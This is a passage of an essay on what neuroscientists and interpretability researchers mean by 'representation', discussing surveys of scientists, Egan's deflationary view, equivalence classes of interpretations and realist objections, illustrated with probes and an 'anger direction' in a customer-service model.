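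Levels 2 and 3 allow for error in different ways. Suppose that cells in the brain's face area respond to an electrical outlet exactly as they do to a face. At Level 1, they represent "face or outlet". If their task is to help identify other people, responding to the outlet is a mistake. Similarly, the ten calm messages that activate the anger direction are mistakes if its task is to find angry customers. A limited reader can also cause mistakes, because the activations may separate two kinds of message in a way that a linear decoder can't use.

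At Level 3, researchers can start from a particular failure and look for the state that caused it. If a robot's hand closes on empty air, they look for the state that made it act as if something were there. If the model responds to "HAPPY BIRTHDAY TO YOUR TEAM" with an apology, they look for the state that made it act as if the customer were angry. They may instead find that the state was correct and the rest of the system misused it, which is one way to describe someone who reaches the wrong way while wearing image-flipping glasses.

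Somebody still has to decide what the face area's task is. If it is to find face-shaped objects, the response to the outlet is correct. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 cannot settle such disagreements. Evidence of use doesn't settle them either. Neuroscientists have known for decades which part of a frog's brain makes it snap at prey, but people still disagree about what the activity there represents, as Neander and Millikan do about toads. Level 3 also leaves out states that will become useful later, such as a foreign phrase memorised by sound before learning the language.

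In this scheme, intention plays a role when a researcher chooses the task or when someone outside the system puts one of its states to a new use, but it has no level of its own. For example, a security system could use a person's brain activity as a signature, regardless of what that activity represents in the brain.

### What scientists call a representation

A word with several senses does little harm if people know which one they are using. Favela and Machery (2023), in *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, tested how researchers apply the concept. Their survey was completed by 736 psychologists, neuroscientists and philosophers from several countries, some of whom were excluded from the analysis. Respondents read short descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated their agreement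 with six statements: that the response represented the pictures, was about them, identified them, carried information about them, responded to them or processed them.

The great majority said that cognition involves representations. But on average, the neuroscientists and psychologists neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain activity represented the faces. Their answers clustered around the middle rather than splitting into two opposed camps. They were more willing to say that the activity responded to the faces, processed them or carried information about them.

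Favela and Machery also varied the descriptions, in ways that match several of the conditions philosophers have proposed:

- It made little difference whether the vehicle was a single neuron or a whole brain area.
- Psychologists were more willing to say "represents" when an area responded only to faces than when it also responded to houses. The effect on neuroscientists was too small to be significant.
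- Evidence that the area played a part in a wider network had no detectable effect on whether people said "represents".
- When an area that responds to faces responded once to a house, neuroscientists and psychologists tended to deny that it had misrepresented the house.

The last result is surprising, because most philosophers think something can represent only if it can also misrepresent. Favela and Machery tentatively conclude that the scientists' concept is imprecise, and warn that this could lead to disputes no experiment can resolve. They suggest that scientists should either reform the concept or give it up, but don't say which.

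Someone with a clear concept of representation might still give a neutral answer if they thought a short description left out facts they needed. But one of the descriptions included a fact they would likely have needed, the area's role in a wider network, and the answers hardly changed.

In a commentary on the survey, Richmond (2023) accepts that scientists don't seem to use the concept of representation to sort brain activity into representations and everything else. He doesn't think this means they must reform or abandon the concept, because concepts can be useful in other ways. Researchers have studied misinformation with models of how viruses spread, and traffic with the equations for fluids. Asking these researchers whether they agree that "the traffic is a fluid" wouldn't show whether the equations help. Richmond would rather find out what scientists can do once they describe something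 as a representation, such as which predictions they make. He doesn't claim that the concept would pass this test.

This is a good reply to the suggestion that scientists should drop the concept, but it is less helpful to a safety team that reads "this direction represents deception" in a report. The team would be alarmed to hear that the direction doesn't really represent deception, whereas a traffic engineer readily accepts that traffic isn't really a fluid.

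The respondents judged brains, not AI models, and there doesn't seem to be a comparable experiment with machine-learning researchers. The nearest evidence, a poll that Baker and colleagues describe as informal and preliminary, is much weaker. At a computational neuroscience conference in 2024, they asked visitors to their poster which level they had in mind when they thought about representations, and which they relied on in their papers. Some thought at a higher level than they published at, but nobody did the reverse.

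*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) reports a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers about the insides of models. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. For instance, a paper might report a successful probe and say that the model "encodes" the concept, which can suggest that the model uses it. The count depends on how strongly one reads words like "encodes", which some researchers may use loosely out of habit.

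### Egan's deflationary view

The philosopher Frances Egan has a different explanation of why it is hard to say what a brain state represents. In a discussion with Favela published by Middlebrooks (2025), she said the issue matters because people take talk of representations as a sign that science has made great progress in understanding the mind. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* treats the vehicles (the states that carry content) as real but their content as pragmatic. A theory of vision describes which cells respond to what and how they affect other cells. Calling the cells' activity a representation of an edge adds what Egan's *Precis of Deflating Mental Representation* calls a "gloss" to this causal account, and scientists choose the gloss partly because it suits their interests.

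A state in the face area, for example, varies with many things in the environment. According to *Decoding cognitive neuroscience*, which criticises Egan's view, Egan thinks scientists pick whichever of these things, such as faces, best serves their aims in communicating. For the anger direction, the causal account would include which tokens raise its score and how much the score raises the probability of "Sorry". The label "anger" would be a gloss that connects these facts to what the company wanted to know.

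Egan thinks glosses serve a purpose. In *Reply to Matthen*, she writes that a scientific theory may have to "double back" and show that it has answered the commonsense questions that prompted it, and the gloss shows this. A gloss also lets us judge states as accurate or inaccurate. Whether the direction's response to the birthday message is a mistake depends on the gloss, but the causal account is the same either way. Orlandi (2026), reviewing Egan's *Deflating Mental Representation*, presents her view as an alternative to both realism and fictionalism, which treats talk of representations as a useful fiction.

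Some critics think content belongs in the theory itself. Mace and Roskies, in *Vehicle realism, content pragmatism*, point out that scientists rely on content to identify the vehicles. There are endless directions in a model's activations, and nobody would have picked out this one without looking for anger. That is true, but it shows only that researchers used the label to find the direction. It might still be possible to explain the direction's effects without referring to anger.

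Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, raises a harder problem about electronic gates. Take a gate whose output voltage is high only when both its inputs are high. It computes AND if high voltage stands for "yes", but OR if low voltage does, because the output is low whenever either input is low. Egan wants the theory to include the mathematical function that a system computes. But nothing in the gate itself seems to determine which function that is, and Shagrir suggests that it depends on what the voltages represent. If so, Egan can't include the function in the theory while leaving out what the voltages represent. If she described only the voltages, the theory would no longer specify what the gate computes.

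### What an interpreter can tell apart

Joshi and colleagues make interpretation depend on how the interpreter can interact with the model, rather than on the interpreter's interests. They compare two iron filings, one magnetised. Someone who can only look at, weigh and pick up the filings can't tell which is which, but someone with a magnet can. Different methods likewise reveal different structure in a neural network. With a given set of methods, researchers can narrow the possible interpretations to a group that those methods can't tell apart, which Joshi and colleagues call an equivalence class.

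Suppose an autoencoder has to store two facts about each message: a, which is 1 if the message is angry, and n, which is 1 if it is in capitals. It could store them as

z = (a, n).

Another autoencoder could store

z = (a + n, a − n).

Suppose one autoencoder has separate entries for a message's anger, a, and its use of capitals, n, while another has entries for a + n and a − n. Both can rebuild the message's activation perfectly, because half the sum of the second pair gives a and half the difference gives n. Only the first has an entry for anger, but a researcher can't tell from the quality of the rebuilding which autoencoder they have. They can find out by retyping messages in capitals. If the anger stays the same, one entry changes in the first autoencoder and both change in the second. But if anger and capitals always change together in the available data, the researcher can't use these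 comparisons to separate them.

Joshi and colleagues therefore ask which distinctions hold up under all the available interactions, rather than whether a feature matches one of the world's true underlying variables. They treat two descriptions as equivalent for the interpreter's purposes if both hold up equally well under every one of those interactions.

Interpreters discover what a feature represents rather than determine it, so this account differs from Egan's, though the two may sound alike. Interpretations depend on the interpreter mainly through how much the interpreter can find out. A new kind of experiment can rule out interpretations that earlier ones allowed, whereas a change of interest only gives a reason to prefer a different description.

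The difference matters for a 2025 proposal by Neel Nanda and colleagues that researchers should judge interpretability work by its success on measurable tasks chosen to stand in for a larger goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task supports a broader conclusion only if it rules out other explanations that would also account for the success but would not hold elsewhere. For example, the probe in case B might pass such a test just because the angry customers in the test typed in capitals.

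### The realist objection

Realists think a state's content is a fact about the state, regardless of what anyone wants to know about it. They object that if content depends on the interpreter's purpose, it is hard to see how a label could be wrong. Whoever called the layer 29 feature "references to coffee" could say the label suited their purposes, and the sentence about the coffin wouldn't refute them. It is also hard to see how content that people chose for convenience could explain anything the model did.

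The objection can take the form of a dilemma, which Richmond describes in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* and finds in Karen Neander, William Ramsey and others. If being a representation is trivial, deflationists seem to agree with eliminativists, who say that there are no representations in any serious sense. If it isn't trivial, a realist can put the interpreter's purposes into the definition of representation, and the deflationist is then a realist too. Hutto and Myin develop the first side of the dilemma in *Deflating deflationism about mental representation*, arguing that deflationism removes the main reason for positing mental representations at all. They would welcome this result, since they defend an account of the mind on which much cognition doesn't need representations with content.

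The best reply about error is that our purpose determines which question we are asking, but not the answer. Even if the description "references to coffee" suits someone's purpose well, it still gives the wrong prediction for the funeral sentence.

Richmond describes certain cells in a mouse's brain whose activity varies both with where the mouse is and with which way it is about to turn. The activity varies with the coming turn only because mice move to one side as they prepare for it, which is a good reason to describe the cells as representing location. Scientists can also prefer a description because it needs fewer exceptions or fits better with what they know about the rest of the brain, and none of these reasons is a matter of taste.

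On Richmond's account, we call something a misrepresentation to mark it as a departure from the pattern we want to explain. Mineralogists similarly call a crystal imperfect when it doesn't fit the standard form. They can usually ignore the imperfections, but may study them if they reveal how crystals grow. Neuroscientists can likewise set aside most errors in face perception but still study why people see faces in electrical outlets.

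A realist will find this too weak, because a model that treats an honest customer as a fraudster surely gets the customer wrong, whatever anyone is trying to explain. Richmond can agree that the customer isn't a fraudster and that the model shouldn't have treated them as one. On his account, our interests affect the narrower question of whether to count a particular state as misrepresenting the customer. One team might say that a direction misrepresented the customer, while another might say that it accurately represented something else and that later layers used it incorrectly.

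The reply about explanation is that the causal account and the gloss explain different things. For Egan, the causal account explains the apology, because the rise in the score made "Sorry" more likely. A deflationist can add that the gloss "anger" explains why the apology usually suits the customer, which nobody could explain in terms of activations and tokens alone.

Richmond goes further and says that representational language helps us find the causal account. If you found an unfamiliar computer on a beach, you might suppose that its voltages stood for 1s and 0s. You could then use logic as a model of the wiring and predict that putting in a 1 would produce a 0. Predictions like this will fail if the wiring isn't organised in the way the model requires. So although you chose the label, it helps to explain the machine only if the machine has the right structure.

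Richmond answers the dilemma by declining to say what representation is. An ecologist can truthfully explain a change in a fish population by a decline in the number of trees, even though biologists have no good definition of "fish" or "tree". Richmond thinks a neuroscientist can similarly make true claims about the brain in representational terms without defining representation. He considers this a form of realism because the neurons and the causal structure are real and the explanations describe them.

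These replies preserve the idea that labels can be true or false, but not the idea that each state has exactly one content. Whether that matters depends on the case. Suppose one team says that a direction represents "angry customer" and another says "customer who needs an apology". They can test whether the direction fires for a calm customer whose parcel never arrived, and whether the model's reply to that customer depends on it. If the two labels predict different results, the experiment can count against one of them. If they predict the same results in every experiment, the teams probably couldn't learn anything more about the network by agreeing on a single label.

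The purpose-relative view is less satisfying for questions other than how a system works. Baker and colleagues allow that it can matter whether a person is really responsible, or whether an animal is really in pain. They also say their levels aren't meant to settle what it takes to have a mind, or to understand or believe something. Someone who asks whether a model lied wants to know whether it believed what it said, and may not accept that the answer depends on why they are asking.
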